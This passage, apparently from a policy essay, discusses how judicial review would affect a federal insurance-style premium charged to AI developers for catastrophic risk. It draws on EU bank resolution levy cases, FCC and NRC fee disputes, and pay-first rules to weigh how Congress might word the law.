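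A full comment period before each quarterly update would make the updates useless. Instead, the agency could take comments once on the formula that turns near misses and test results into a premium, then publish only the new inputs each quarter. The phone fund works much like this. The private administrator submits its cost forecasts at least 60 days before each quarter, and the FCC announces the charge and has 14 days to revise it. A developer could use a similar period to correct a miscounted incident, but not to reargue the formula.

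Rivals' data are harder to handle, because a developer's share of the bill depends on other developers' exposure. The European Union faced this problem with the Single Resolution Board, which collects money from banks to pay for winding up those that fail. The board compares banks on several measures of risk and multiplies each bank's basic contribution by between 0.8 and 1.5. Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a German bank, complained that it could not check its 2017 bill without its competitors' confidential figures.

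The EU's lower court sided with the bank in 2020 and objected to parts of the pricing rules. On appeal, the Court of Justice upheld the rules but still annulled the bank's bill because the Single Resolution Board had not given adequate reasons for it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Annulment of the decision of the Single Resolution Board*, 2021). The board could protect competitors' secrets, but it had to give banks enough anonymous, aggregate data to see how it had classified them.

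The board lost again in late 2023, when the lower court annulled the 2021 contributions of six French banks and Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls Single Resolution Board's decision concerning 2021 contributions*. This time the board had failed to explain the yearly target for the whole industry, from which it calculated each bank's share. Three more banks won in January 2024, according to Agence Europe's *General Court of EU annuls three decisions on bank contributions*. An AI agency would likewise have to justify both the industry's $4.41 billion total and each developer's share.

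Anonymity protects five developers much less well than it protects thousands of banks. American trade officials use a better method for such small groups. They show companies' confidential data to the other side's lawyers, who must not share it with their clients. The agency could also reduce the need to share confidential data by scoring developers against fixed standards instead of against one another. A developer could then check its bill using only its own audit and the industry's total exposure.

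### Who would sue over a premium that is too low?

Supporters of strict review can point out that developers have the money and motive to find mistakes that a busy agency would miss. A lawsuit also forces the agency to produce its records. If an official had favored one company after a private meeting, lawyers for that company's rivals would have a good chance of discovering it.

Lawsuits would mainly guard against premiums that are too high. Suppose the agency chose the geometric mean to please the industry and charged $246 million. The state would lose $636 million a year on average, but no developer would sue, and an ordinary taxpayer generally has no right to sue over the government's finances. If the industry's total bill were fixed, rivals would have a reason to challenge one developer's discount, but not a total that was too low. Congress could ask its own auditor, the Government Accountability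 Office, to recalculate the total each year and publish any difference.

The case against strict review is that it favors rich litigants. The government spends $4 million to $7 million a year on the terrorism insurance program, and a developer could spend several times that on one case. The agency might settle for $600 million to avoid the risk of losing, and no judge would examine that figure. Congress should at least require the agency to publish every settlement and its reasons for agreeing to it.

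Agencies may also choose crude formulas because they are easy to defend. A judge can check a fee of $6.41 per mile with simple arithmetic. A similar charge on compute would be nearly as easy to defend, but it would be no lower for a developer with better containment. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst similarly argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that, after losing in court in the 1970s, the federal car safety agency shifted from writing new standards to ordering recalls, which it found easier to defend. However, Jason and Susan Webb Yackee (2010) studied a large sample of federal rules and found little sign that procedural requirements seriously slow agencies down.

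The worry about crude formulas seems justified for AI premiums, because the safety adjustments rest on the weakest data and a developer can contest each one. This is a better reason to settle the method in advance than to abolish judicial review. Judges are good at noticing when an agency ignored an alternative or broke its own rules, even if they don't know the true probability of a catastrophe.

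### Wording that would change the result

Congress could decide several of these disputes before they reach a court.

| Choice in the law | Effect on a developer's lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Define the premium as probability times covered loss | Leaves less room to argue about "actuarially sound" |
| Name the arithmetic mean | Ends the argument for the median, but makes panel membership more contentious |
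| Authorize an ambiguity loading and fix its weight | Protects the extra $530 million |
| Require an official to approve every outside figure | Defeats most claims that a private body set the price |
| Require payment before a lawsuit | Removes the reward for delay |
| Send all challenges to one appeals court, with a short deadline | Prevents conflicting rulings on one formula |

If Congress names the mean in the statute, judges can't reject that method as arbitrary, as they could if the agency had chosen it. But Congress might choose badly and take years to correct the mistake. It could instead make the mean the default and let the agency depart from it after public comment.

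A developer that could withhold $882 million during a lawsuit would earn about $35 million a year on the money at 4% interest, so it might sue even if it expected to lose. Requiring payment before a challenge would remove that incentive. American taxpayers must already pay the full amount before suing for a refund in an ordinary federal court. The choice between a fee and a tax could matter here, although it made no difference to Congress's power to delegate. A separate law blocks most lawsuits to stop the collection of a tax, but in 2012 the Supreme Court held that it did not cover a charge that Congress had labeled a penalty. Congress can avoid the question by writing the payment rule into the indemnity law.

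A pay-first rule is fair only if refunds are reliable. In the phone case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a court might be unable to order a refund of charges already paid. The law should guarantee refunds with interest and specify whether the agency may recalculate a premium that a court has rejected. If it may not, one badly explained average could cost the state the whole year's premium. In 1993, a federal appeals court found that the NRC had not adequately explained how it divided its yearly fees among the companies it licensed. The court left the fees in place while the NRC improved its explanation, partly because the NRC might never have recovered the refunded money.

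Courts may soon have less power to cancel a flawed formula for everyone. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges who strike down a rule may cancel it for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If they may not, a developer that won its case could have its own premium recalculated while its four rivals kept paying under the old formula until they sued too.
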